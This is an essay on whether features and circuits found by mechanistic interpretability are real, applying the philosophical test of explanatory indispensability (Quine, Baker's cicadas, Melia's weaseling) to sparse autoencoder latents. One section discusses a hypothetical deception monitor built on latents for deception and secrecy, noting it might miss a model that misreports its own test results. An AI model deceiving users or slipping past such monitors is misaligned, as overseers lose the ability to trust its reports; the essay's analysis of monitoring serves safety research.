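# Which internal representations of neural networks are real: explanatory indispensability as a test

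## What does it mean to ask whether a feature is real?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the parts and processes inside it. It is needed because engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Researchers who examine trained networks report finding things such as a "feature" for the Golden Gate Bridge or a "circuit" that works out which noun is the indirect object of a sentence. It is still disputed whether these are parts of the network or products of the method used to find them, and Barez and colleagues list the question among the field's open problems. One proposed test, from the philosophy of science, is that we should believe in posits that are explanatorily indispensable. A posit is an entity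 that an explanation assumes to exist, and it is explanatorily indispensable if the best explanation gets worse without it.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. In a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for every possible next token. Layers of units, called neurons, connect the input to the output. Each neuron produces a number for each token, called its activation. Training sets the weights, the numbers that determine how the activations of one layer combine into those of the next. For a given token, the activations of a layer with d neurons form a vector x, a point in d-dimensional space.

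*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recounts that early work on image networks found single neurons that responded to visual concepts a person could name. Interpreting single neurons in this way often fails in language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of one neuron that fires for pictures of cats and also for pictures of cars.

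So researchers turned to directions. A direction is a line through the space of activation vectors. How far x lies along it is measured by the dot product v·x, where v is a vector of length 1 that points that way. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A neuron is the special case in which v has a single non-zero entry, and every other direction mixes several neurons. The best-known example comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. It reports a direction in the model's middle layer along which the activation vector reaches far when the text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's public announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, describes it as a specific combination of neurons that activates on a mention or a picture of the bridge.

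A researcher who already has a concept in mind can use a probe to find a direction for it. For the bridge, the researcher collects passages about it and passages about other things, records x for each, and fits a vector b so that b·x is high for the first group and low for the second. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the layer, but not that anything else in the network depends on it.

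### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that networks store information along directions in general is the linear representation hypothesis. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give it an exact form. Take m properties that a text t might have, and let z(t) be the list of m numbers recording how far t has each of them. The hypothesis is that the layer's activation vector f(t) satisfies

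f(t) = A z(t)

where A is a table of numbers with d rows and m columns. Each column is a vector belonging to one property. The activation vector is then a sum: so much of the bridge vector, so much of the San Francisco vector, and so on down the list.

The equation allows m to be larger than d. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more properties than they have neurons by giving the properties directions that are nearly at right angles. Because the angles are not exact, a text with one property also registers slightly on the directions of others. This interference stays small as long as any given text has only a few of the properties. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k properties are present at a time, on the order of k² log m neurons are enough to store all m and read each of them back with a dot product, up to a small error. For a fixed k, the number of storable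 properties therefore grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

They also distinguish the vector that a property adds to the activations from the vector used to read the property off. Suppose that, in two dimensions, each unit of bridge adds (1, 0) and each unit of San Francisco adds (1, 1). A text with 2 units of bridge and 3 of San Francisco then gives x = (5, 3). The dot product of x with the bridge's own vector is 5, which is too high because San Francisco contributes 3. The dot product with (1, −1), which is at right angles to San Francisco's vector, is 2, the correct amount. So "the bridge direction" can mean either (1, 0) or (1, −1), and someone who calls it real has to say which one they mean.

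The equation also does not supply the list of properties, and this further gap matters more for the question of what is real. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which popularized the superposition hypothesis, notes that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces such a list without labels. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activation vectors of the first. Templeton and colleagues used the standard two-step design. The first step turns x into a long list of numbers, most of them zero:

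uᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

where ReLU replaces any negative number by zero, and training sets the vector eᵢ and the number cᵢ. The second step tries to rebuild x from that list:

x̂ = b + u₁(x)d₁ + u₂(x)d₂ + …

The list of directions d₁, d₂, … is the dictionary. One entry together with its activation uᵢ is a latent. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following quantity small, on average over a great many activation vectors:

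‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ uᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total activation of the latents, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. The solution with the lowest total loss reconstructs each vector fairly well from a few entries. Neither term measures meaning or what the model's later layers do with x.

Anthropic's team trained three dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, and the reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never activated over a sample of ten million tokens.

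The entries come without names, so researchers interpret each one by collecting the texts on which it is most active, proposing a description, and testing it. Entry 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary is the bridge latent. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, graded about a thousand activating passages from 0 to 3 for fit with the description, and the passages with strong activation scored high. The latent also had the highest average activation of any latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it responded to photographs although the SAE was trained only on text. The team then tried an intervention, deliberately changing an internal activation and watching the output. When they held the latent at ten times its normal maximum, Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

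The name fits less well when the latent is only weakly active, since the text may then be about other bridges or other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time the latent is active. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little and point out that the largest ones have the most effect on behaviour. That seems a fair defence of the label as shorthand, but it doesn't explain most of the latent's activations.

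Latents can also serve as nodes in a circuit, a connected part of the network that researchers credit with a particular computation. Older circuits consisted of the model's own components, such as attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The Anthropic team took a first step towards circuits made of latents with the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much less likely the correct answer, Sacramento, became relative to Albany. The five latents with the largest effects were those for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which look like the steps a person would follow to reach the answer. The team calls the example somewhat cherry-picked.

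### One word for several things

Authors apply the word "feature" to nearly every object described so far. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function of the text that can exist independently of any language model, so the bridge feature would exist even if nobody had ever built a network. The older vision work looked for features in single neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a review, defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, don't require a feature to correspond to a concept. They define it as a subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word only for a unit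 of the SAE. Bereska and Gavves use a stricter definition, in which a feature is a fundamental unit of the network's representations that cannot be decomposed into simpler independent factors.

The claim that Sonnet has a bridge feature is true by stipulation under some of these definitions and a substantial discovery under others. A single paper can switch between the two kinds. Templeton and colleagues introduce features as meaningful concepts that a network represents as directions, but soon also use the word for the units of their SAE. Later they report that Sonnet can list every London borough while the largest dictionary has entries for only about 60% of them, and they infer that the model contains many more features than they have found. This inference makes sense only if features are concepts the network represents, because an SAE cannot miss its own units. It is safer to call a dictionary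 entry a latent, treat it as a candidate feature, and keep "feature" for a property or variable that the network encodes and uses.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace part of the confusion to a distinction that philosophers of mind routinely draw between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, here a direction or a pattern of neurons, and the content is what that state represents, here the Golden Gate Bridge. "The Golden Gate Bridge feature" can mean either, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

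### Three claims

Someone who says that the bridge feature is real may be making any of three claims:

- (a) The direction exists.
- (b) The direction is a unit in which the network itself computes.
- (c) The direction represents something in the world, namely the bridge.

Claim (a) is true but uninformative, because a d-dimensional space contains every direction, including randomly chosen ones, and each direction assigns a number to every text. A feature in Joshi and colleagues' purely geometric sense is real in this way, which is why they treat its meaning as a separate question.

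Claim (b) is that the later layers use the quantity along this direction as one of their variables, so that a description of the computation in terms of "how much bridge" would follow what the network does. This is a stronger claim than that the information is present. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers speak of representation, and distinguishes whether a state carries information, whether the information is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but in a form that needs much further processing. Other information may be easy to decode and still have no effect on behaviour. Similarly, on the Kobe Bryant prompt in Sonnet, only three of the ten most strongly active latents were among the ten whose removal changed the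 answer most.

It is also not enough for (b) that the network uses the direction somehow. When Sonnet processes the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the latent for the bridge itself is the most active, but latents for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks are also active. Sonnet may have five variables here, or it may have fewer that the dictionary has split into five. A different dictionary might split them differently.

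Claim (c) concerns content. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that models do form something like concepts, but it also presents the sceptic's case. Any system that learns to predict data from a complicated source will end up with internal variables that correlate with variables in the source, so correlating specifically with the bridge is not enough to make a variable *about* the bridge. It is also unclear which content to assign. In ordinary text the bridge, its name and the way tourists write about San Francisco mostly appear together, so a latent that tracks one will largely track the others. Philosophers add conditions for content beyond correlation, concerning what the state does in the system or how it came to do it, but they disagree about which conditions are right.

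Claims (b) and (c) can each be true without the other. A network might compute with a variable for which people have no concept. Bereska and Gavves mention images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a classifier's answer, which some researchers interpret as a sign of such variables. Conversely, a network might represent New York City without having a unit for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York State would together identify it.

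### Why full access does not settle it

Researchers who have a model's weights can record every activation, change any of them and rerun the same input as often as they like. Beckmann and Queloz stress that this far exceeds what anyone can do with a brain, but they also report little agreement on an overall framework.

The problem with claim (b) is partly mathematical. Suppose the next layer multiplies x by a matrix of weights W. If we replace x by Rx and W by WR⁻¹, where R is any invertible matrix, the product is unchanged because WR⁻¹Rx = Wx. The two networks give identical outputs but have different axes, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either set. The neurons' own axes are special where a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately. But the Anthropic team worked on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and to a first approximation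 it has no such preferred axes.

Superposition makes the problem worse because, if m is larger than d, the equation x = Az has many solutions for z even when A is known, just as one equation in two unknowns does. The SAE arrives at one of them because researchers train it to favour few active entries. That preference may match how the network works, but this is a hypothesis that nobody can confirm just by inspecting the weights. Williams and colleagues go further and question whether a single true decomposition exists.

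Claim (c) faces a simpler obstacle, which is that inspecting the weights alone cannot reveal a relation between them and a bridge in California. Some of the theories that Beckmann and Queloz discuss hold that a representation's content depends on its function, and that its function depends on a history of selection, which for a network is its training. On such a theory, even a complete list of the weights would omit the training history that gives the direction its content.

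More measurement will narrow these disputes, but we also have to decide what would count as a unit or as a representation. Even a proof that a method recovers a unique answer would not settle that, because it is a statement about what one can recover, as Joshi and colleagues put it, and not about what exists. One candidate criterion is indispensability, in the tradition of the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that we are committed to whatever must exist for our accepted theories to be true.

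### What a deception monitor would track

Whether a feature is real matters in practice. Templeton and colleagues found several latents in Sonnet that respond to deception, secrecy, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. An AI company might take the direction v of one such latent, compute v·x on every token its model processes, and raise an alarm when the result exceeds a threshold.

If only claim (a) holds, the alarm relies on a number that happened to correlate with deceptive text in the company's tests, and there is no particular reason to expect the correlation to hold in a new setting. If (b) holds as well, the number is a variable in the model's own computation, but it could represent deception as a *topic*. The alarm would then go off when the model summarises a spy novel, but not when it misreports its own test results to a user. The Anthropic team warns that knowing about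 lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and says that its work does not show any of the features to be useful for safety.

The company needs claim (c), and with the right content. On the standard philosophical view, which Williams and colleagues set out, to deceive is to cause a false belief on purpose, and to lie is to assert what one does not believe. A direction that tracked deception in this sense would have to track something like the model's beliefs and aims, and it is controversial whether current models have any. On a weaker definition, a model deceives whenever its answers predictably mislead people, whatever goes on inside it. But a company that adopts this definition gives up the main reason for looking inside the model, which was to catch deception that isn't evident from the outputs.

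## How does explanatory indispensability decide what exists?

Philosophers developed the indispensability test in a dispute about numbers. Platonists hold that numbers, sets and other mathematical objects exist, and nominalists deny it. If these objects exist, they have no location and cause nothing, so no instrument could detect one. Platonists can instead offer as evidence the fact that scientists seem unable to do without these objects.

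### Quine's criterion of ontological commitment

In *On What There Is* (1948), Quine distinguished what a theory is committed to from whether we should accept it. To identify a theory's ontological commitments, he proposed rewriting it in first-order logic, a formal language in which existence claims take the form ∃x, "there is an x such that". The commitments are the things that must be among the values of x for the theory to be true. A biologist who says that some species can interbreed is committed to species as well as to animals, unless she can rephrase the claim to mention only animals.

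Rephrasing often works. "The number of cows in the field is 2" seems to mention a number, but if Fx means that x is a cow in the field, we can write:

∃x∃y(Fx ∧ Fy ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z(Fz → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

"There are two cows in the field" can be restated without numbers: there is a cow in the field and another cow in the field, and any cow in the field is one of those two. The restatement commits us only to cows. Alan Baker (2009), in *Mathematical Explanation in Science*, points out that this method fails for "The number of cows in the field is prime". The restatement would have to cover every prime (2, or 3, or 5, and so on), and first-order logic has no infinitely long sentences. Someone whose theory needs this sentence therefore seems to need numbers.

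### The Quine–Putnam argument

The criterion leaves open which theories to accept. Quine's answer was naturalism, the view that science itself is our best guide to what exists and that philosophy has no higher standpoint from which to overrule it. Together with work by Hilary Putnam, this led to the following argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* gives in roughly this form:

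1. We should believe in all the entities that our best scientific theories cannot do without, and in no others.
2. Our best scientific theories cannot do without mathematical entities.
3. So we should believe in mathematical entities.

Although this version of the indispensability argument is named after Quine and Putnam, Putnam explicitly rejected key elements of it in 2012, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics*.

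Naturalism supports the "no others" in the first premise. The "all" comes from confirmational holism, the view that evidence confirms or disconfirms theories as wholes. On this view, an experiment that confirms a prediction of quantum mechanics supports the mathematics in the theory along with the particles. The argument targets people who believe in electrons but not in numbers. They typically believe in electrons because electrons are indispensable to physics, and Quine accused them of a double standard for not accepting numbers on the same grounds.

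"Cannot do without" needs a careful definition, because any entity can be eliminated from a theory. The logician William Craig proved that, for any theory whose consequences a mechanical procedure can list, there is a second theory that has all the same consequences in a chosen vocabulary and uses no other terms. If we chose a vocabulary without electrons, the second theory would still predict everything observable that the original does. But it would be an endless list of consequences without a small set of principles behind them. The encyclopedia therefore counts an entity as dispensable only if removing it leaves an attractive theory, judged by the usual standards of empirical success, simplicity, unifying power, explanatory power and fertility. Indispensability then depends on how theories compare on these standards, and two people who weigh simplicity and explanatory power differently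 can disagree about what is indispensable without either making a logical mistake.

Holism was the argument's weak point. Penelope Maddy objected that scientists don't treat their theories as wholes. By 1860 atoms were indispensable to the best chemistry, yet some scientists doubted them until experimenters tested them directly in the early twentieth century. Scientists also use assumptions that nobody believes. For example, they often analyse waves as if the water were infinitely deep. Since naturalists should respect scientific practice, Maddy concluded that they should drop holism, and the first premise with it. Elliott Sober added that evidence supports a hypothesis only by favouring it over its competitors. All scientific theories use the same core of mathematics, so no experiment favours that core over a rival.

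### From whole theories to explanations

Defenders of the argument responded by narrowing it. Most scientific realists, who believe that the unobservable entities of successful science exist, rely on inference to the best explanation, which means believing a hypothesis because, if true, it would explain the facts better than its competitors. For instance, physicists found energy missing from the products of a decay and explained the loss by a particle that had escaped detection, the neutrino. This gives us a reason to believe in neutrinos that doesn't depend on confirming the rest of the theory.

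Hartry Field made the connection to mathematics in the introduction to *Realism, Mathematics and Modality* (1989). On his formulation, if a belief plays an ineliminable part in good explanations of the phenomena, we have reason to hold it, whether or not it concerns anything observable. Field is himself a nominalist, so he accepted this principle and set out to show that mathematics is eliminable. The explicit argument grew out of an exchange in the early 2000s between Mark Colyvan, a platonist, and Joseph Melia, a nominalist. They agreed that being indispensable to science is not enough and that mathematics would have to be indispensable to its explanations. Baker then stated the argument as follows:

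1. If our best scientific theories need a certain entity in order to explain something, we should believe in that entity.
2. Some scientific explanations need mathematical objects.
3. So we should believe in mathematical objects.

This version does not depend on holism, and it seems to avoid commitment to infinitely deep water, provided that the depth is a convenience and explains nothing. But it needs an actual example of mathematics explaining something physical.

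### The cicadas

Baker's example is the periodical cicada, a North American insect that spends most of its life underground as a larva and emerges briefly as an adult. The life cycle lasts 13 years in some groups and 17 in others. Biologists wondered why both numbers are prime.

One proposed answer is that prime cycles help the cicadas to avoid other periodic species, such as predators, or other cicadas with which they would produce badly timed offspring. Suppose a predator is abundant every 4 years. Cicadas with a 12-year cycle that meet it once will meet it every time they emerge, because 12 is a multiple of 4. Cicadas with a 13-year cycle will meet it only every 52 years. In general, two species meet at intervals given by the lowest common multiple of their cycles, and this equals the full product of the two numbers only when they have no common factor greater than 1. A prime number has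 no common factor with any smaller number, apart from 1. The intervals, in years, are:

| Cicada cycle | 2-year predator | 3-year | 4-year | 5-year | 6-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 | 12 |
| 13 | 26 | 39 | 52 | 65 | 78 |
| 14 | 14 | 42 | 28 | 70 | 42 |
| 15 | 30 | 15 | 60 | 15 | 30 |
| 16 | 16 | 48 | 16 | 80 | 48 |
| 17 | 34 | 51 | 68 | 85 | 102 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 36 | 90 | 18 |

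An 18-year cycle does slightly better than a 17-year one against the 5-year predator, but only because the cycle is longer. In both cases the cicadas meet the predator on every fifth emergence. Against the other four predators, the 17-year cycle does far better.

In Baker's explanation, periodic organisms are likely to evolve prime periods because rarely coinciding with other species is an evolutionary advantage and, by a theorem of number theory, prime periods coincide least. If ecological conditions restrict the cicadas of some region to periods between 14 and 18 years, they are likely to evolve a period of 17 years. The theorem, which is about numbers, is an essential step in this explanation.

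The biology is less certain than the theorem. Nobody has direct evidence that the cicadas' ancestors had periodic predators, and fossils are unlikely to provide it. Many other cicada species have cycles that are not prime, and a rival hypothesis attributes the 13- and 17-year cycles to delays in development, which often come in steps of four years. Drekalović, in *Mathematical Explanation as Part of an (Im)perfect Scientific Explanation*, argues that the cicada case has serious shortcomings compared with that of the bridges of Königsberg. Nobody could find a walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Euler showed that this was because a walker who passes through a piece of land uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave, so at most two pieces of land, the first and the last, can have an odd number of bridges. All four in Königsberg had an odd number. This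 explanation doesn't rely on uncertain history. The cicada case remains the standard example, but an argument that starts from it is only as strong as its explanation of the cycles.

Bangu (2006) objects that the argument is circular. If we want to explain why the cycles are *prime*, we have already assumed that there are numbers for "prime" to describe, which no nominalist will grant. Baker replies that the data are only that one cycle lasts 13 years and the other 17, which first-order logic can express without numbers. The platonist claims only tentatively that both are prime, even if biologists take it for granted. If the best explanation of the two cycles turns out to involve number theory, we accept the explanation and the tentative claim together. That seems to me a fair answer to the charge, but it makes the argument depend heavily on exactly how we state what is to be explained.

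### Rewriting science without numbers

Field responded in *Science Without Numbers* (1980) by reformulating a large part of Newton's theory of gravity in terms of points of spacetime and relations between them, such as one point lying between two others or two intervals being the same length. For example, instead of using the number 2 to say that a and b are twice as far apart as c and d, one can say that some point m lies between a and b, and that the intervals from a to m and from m to b are each the same length as the interval from c to d.

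Field also had to explain why mathematics is so useful if it is false. His answer is that mathematics is conservative. Let N be a theory that mentions no mathematical objects and M a body of mathematics. M is conservative if every statement that mentions no mathematical objects and follows from N and M together also follows from N alone. Adding M shortens the derivations but yields no new conclusions about the physical world.

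Critics doubt that this can be done for all of science, quantum mechanics in particular. They also complain that Field's spacetime has so many points, with so rich a structure, that he has brought back under another name most of what he removed. Others find his approach less attractive than ordinary mathematics, which gives very different theories a common framework, because Field has to rewrite them one at a time. In *Good weasel hunting*, Knowles and Liggins report a consensus that the programme was illuminating but unsuccessful. Still, it set the standard for showing that a posit is dispensable, which is to produce the explanation without the posit and show that nothing of value is lost.

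### Taking the posit back

Melia thinks nominalists can avoid this labour. Someone might say that everyone at a seminar had a handout, then add that the person who arrived late did not. Nobody hears this as a contradiction, because the speaker is withdrawing part of what the first statement implied. Melia calls this weaseling, and he thinks scientists do the same with mathematics. A single expression relating two objects and a number can cover every possible distance, whereas without numbers we would need a separate expression for each one ("is one metre from", "is two metres from" and so on). On his view, scientists talk as if there were numbers in order to say things about physical objects that they could not otherwise say, and they are free to add that numbers don't exist.

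Yvonne Raley replies with a dilemma. If Melia can say what remains after the withdrawal, he should write it down, and then he is rewriting science as Field did. If he can't, the scientist has contradicted herself. Knowles and Liggins are unconvinced, because Melia's point is that some facts can be stated only by saying too much and taking some of it back. *Two anti-platonist strategies*, a paper in *Mind*, nevertheless argues that his case for the practice fails.

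Melia himself accepts a limit on weaseling that matters more here. Weaseling is legitimate when the posit helps us *state* the facts. But if the posit helps explain them, taking it back also removes part of the explanation. A physicist can't say that energy is missing because a neutrino carried it off, and then add that there are no neutrinos.

### Explaining or only indexing

Melia and Juha Saatsi, among others, argue that mathematics only ever helps to state explanations. On their view, if a is 7/11 of a metre from b, the number is an index, a label that picks out one distance among many. The distance is what explains, and it does not depend on a three-way relation between a, b and the number 7/11.

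Saatsi applies this to the cicadas. One could lay sticks 13 units long end to end, beside a row of sticks 14 units long, and see how far the rows run before their ends line up. Repeating this with other lengths would show that rows of 13-unit or 17-unit sticks tend to run further before lining up than rows of sticks of neighbouring lengths. The demonstration uses no theorem about primes. Chris Daly and Simon Langford suggest instead explaining each cycle by the ecological history of the particular group of cicadas.

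Baker has two main replies. The first is that these explanations don't generalise. The sticks show only what happens with the lengths we tried, whereas the theorem also applies to other species and to cycles of any length. The second is that they would leave the shared primeness a coincidence, because explaining separately why one group has a 13-year period and another has a 17-year period does not explain why both periods are prime. I think this is right about the question biologists actually asked. Saatsi denies that this is the question that needs an answer, and if we only need to explain why one group takes 13 years, his sticks are a much better explanation.

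The choice of units shows more clearly what indexing involves. In an explanation that mentions two objects 2 metres apart, the number 2 is arbitrary, since feet would serve as well and give a different number. The cicada explanation seems open to the same objection, because thirteen years is 156 months, and 156 is not prime. A 13-year cicada and a 4-year predator still meet every 624 months, which is 52 years, so changing the unit removes the primeness without changing when they meet. Baker answers that the year is a real physical cycle that governs temperature and daylight. Cicadas have to emerge in the right season, so their cycles must last a whole number of years, which is why it matters whether that number is prime.

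Baker is also willing to give up the claim that some particular object, such as the number 13, appears in every adequate explanation. He thinks it is enough for platonism that every adequate explanation refers to some mathematical objects or other. That would establish that mathematical objects exist, though not that any particular set of them is indispensable.

The debate lacks a general way to tell explaining from indexing. Knowles and Liggins complain that nobody has defined a "genuine explanatory role". Everyone agrees that planets and electrons have one, and numbers are supposed to resemble them, but nobody has said in what respect. Baker admits that he can't demonstrate that the mathematics in his example is explanatory. He puts the burden of proof on the nominalist, because biologists talk as though the mathematics were explanatory. Knowles and Liggins answer that biologists can recognise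 a good explanation without a view about which of its parts do the explaining. Their argument seems to me the stronger one.

### Idealisations

Baker's answer to Maddy's example of the infinitely deep water is that such idealisations represent the system but do not explain its behaviour, so the explanatory version of the test never commits us to them. This is plausible for some cases. An explanation that mentions a frictionless slope can usually be restated as a true claim about what happens as friction approaches zero. Other explanations are harder to restate in this way. Scientists treat fluids as continuous, although real fluids consist of separate molecules, and the resulting explanations seem to depend heavily on this assumption.

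Mary Leng accepts that the number theory in the cicada case is explanatory, but denies that it has to be true. She argues that the sequence of years has the structure that number theory describes, so whatever follows from the theory's assumptions will hold of the years even if there are no numbers. Baker replies that this shows how number theory could be an explanatory fiction, but gives no reason to think that it is one. Nobody can explain combustion by phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning bodies released, while denying that phlogiston exists. A historian can still explain why phlogiston made sense of combustion to people at the time. Baker challenges Leng's side to produce one clear case in which an admitted fiction plays a key part in an explanation that we accept.

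The continuous fluid may be such a case. Baker could say that it only represents and does not explain, but there is no agreed way to distinguish the two, so he would need an independent reason for saying so. I think idealisation is the least settled of the objections.

### Harman and Deutsch

Gilbert Harman used a similar test in ethics. In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), he describes a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The observation is evidence for protons because the best explanation of why the physicist had that thought includes a proton passing through the chamber. Harman then imagines someone who comes round a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat, and immediately judges that it is wrong. He argues that we can explain this judgment by what the children did and the observer's upbringing and moral sensibility, without assuming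 that the act really is wrong. Mathematics does better on his account because explanations of scientific observations use it.

Harman thus includes the observer's own reaction in what needs explaining. Seeming to observe a posit doesn't support it if we would have had the same impression whether or not it was there. Nicholas Sturgeon objected that this counterfactual is hard to evaluate. If setting fire to the cat had not been wrong, the act would have had to differ in another way, perhaps by causing no pain, and then the observer might not have condemned it. So we have to decide what to hold fixed before we ask what would happen without the posit.

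In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch proposes a more permissive test, on which something is real if and only if it figures in our best explanation of something. He considers an explanation good if it is hard to vary, meaning that its details cannot be changed without spoiling its account of the facts. He borrows an example from Douglas Hofstadter, in which a network of dominoes tests whether 641 is prime. One domino falls only if the network finds a divisor. That domino never falls because none of its neighbours do, but a better explanation is that 641 is prime. Since this explanation refers to primality, Deutsch concludes that abstractions can be as real as physical objects.

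Deutsch's earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), has an argument that bears on weaseling. Suppose someone says that the Earth stands still, but that everything in the sky looks exactly as it would if the Earth went round the Sun. To work out what we should see, this person has to use the theory that the Earth moves. Their account contains that whole theory, plus a complication that explains nothing further. But Deutsch's criterion is too broad, because metres and frictionless slopes also figure in our best explanations. It needs something like the distinction between explaining and indexing.

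### A working version of the test

Putting these pieces together, a posit earns our commitment if:

1. it occurs in the best explanation of a stated explanandum;
2. removing it makes the explanation worse; and
3. it does explanatory work, and is not mere bookkeeping.

We have to state what we want explained in advance because the verdict can change with the question, as it does between "Why is this cicada's life cycle 13 years?" and "Why are both cicada life cycles prime?" The "best" explanation is only the best of those we have, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that these may all be bad. Our belief in the things it requires is therefore provisional. Chemists were perhaps reasonable to believe in phlogiston until they had a better explanation of burning.

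The second condition requires comparing the explanation with the best rival that lacks the posit. Showing that the original explanation has a gap without the posit isn't enough. The condition also requires saying how the rival is worse, such as by covering fewer cases or treating a pattern as a coincidence.

There is no agreed criterion for the third condition, so applying it takes judgment, but the cases above suggest some signs. A posit is probably bookkeeping if we could swap it for an arbitrary alternative without weakening the explanation, as we can swap metres for feet, or if it helps us describe the facts but can be dropped afterwards without loss. It is more likely to be explanatory if it helps us predict cases we have not yet examined, and if something in the system itself, like the cicadas' dependence on the seasons, gives us a reason to describe things in those terms.

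## How could the criterion be applied to a neural network?

A researcher who wanted to apply these three conditions to a feature or a circuit could proceed in five steps:

1. State what needs explaining, on which inputs, and how precisely.
2. Write the best available explanation that uses the posit.
3. Write the best available explanations that do without it.
4. Compare them for accuracy, simplicity, scope (the range of facts they cover) and fit to the network's intermediate activations.
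5. Ask whether the posit did any of the explaining, or whether an arbitrary substitute would have served equally well.

Step 4 is difficult because interpretability researchers have not agreed on what makes one explanation better than another. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives the example of two teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and published explanations that each looked sound but contradicted each other.

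### Explanatory virtues

Their remedy is a list of explanatory virtues, by which they mean properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They draw these from Bayesian statistics, Thomas Kuhn's and David Deutsch's accounts of good theories, and Carl Hempel's view that explanations appeal to general laws. Several have formulas. The accuracy of an explanation E is P(x|E), the probability that E gives to the data x it was devised to explain. Its fruitfulness is the probability that it gives to data nobody had when it was devised.

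Co-explanation measures how far E ties observations together:

log [ P(x₁, x₂, …|E) / (P(x₁|E) · P(x₂|E) · …) ]

Suppose E gives each of two observations probability 1/2. If E treats them as unrelated, the pair has probability 1/4 and the formula gives log 1, which is zero. If E implies that they always occur together, the pair has probability 1/2 and the formula gives log 2. Baker in effect objected that separate explanations of the 13-year and 17-year cicadas score zero by this formula.

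The simplicity of an explanation E can be measured in at least three ways: by the number of entities it posits, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. Counting entities is the crudest, because a very complicated entity counts the same as a simple one. Deutsch's requirement that an explanation be hard to vary can be formalized as requiring E to be at a local maximum of log P(x|E) − k(E), where k is a measure of complexity, so that no small edit to E improves the balance between accuracy and complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations.

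The criterion can also be used to assess current methods. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders check their explanations for accuracy and simplicity, but these explanations may be easy to vary. Some latents help to reconstruct the activations but hardly affect the network's output, so their values are in effect free parameters, and a researcher can always enlarge the dictionary without giving a clear reason. Circuit studies are better at tracing causes step by step, but they usually treat each circuit separately, even where two tasks share components. A complete record of the arithmetic the network performs on an input ranks lowest. It is perfectly accurate, but it is extremely complex, predicts nothing new and treats every input independently.

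One of their requirements is that the entities in a valid explanation be real parts of the model. An indispensability test cannot include this requirement, because the test is supposed to establish whether those entities are real. Someone applying the test has to decide that by comparing explanations.

### Matching the steps as well as the answers

Two programs can sort a list correctly in different ways. One might repeatedly pick out the smallest remaining item, while the other swaps neighbours. We would have to look at the half-sorted lists to tell which one is running. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, draws a similar distinction for networks. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over some distribution of inputs, to the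 extent that the intermediate activations it predicts at each layer closely match the model's.

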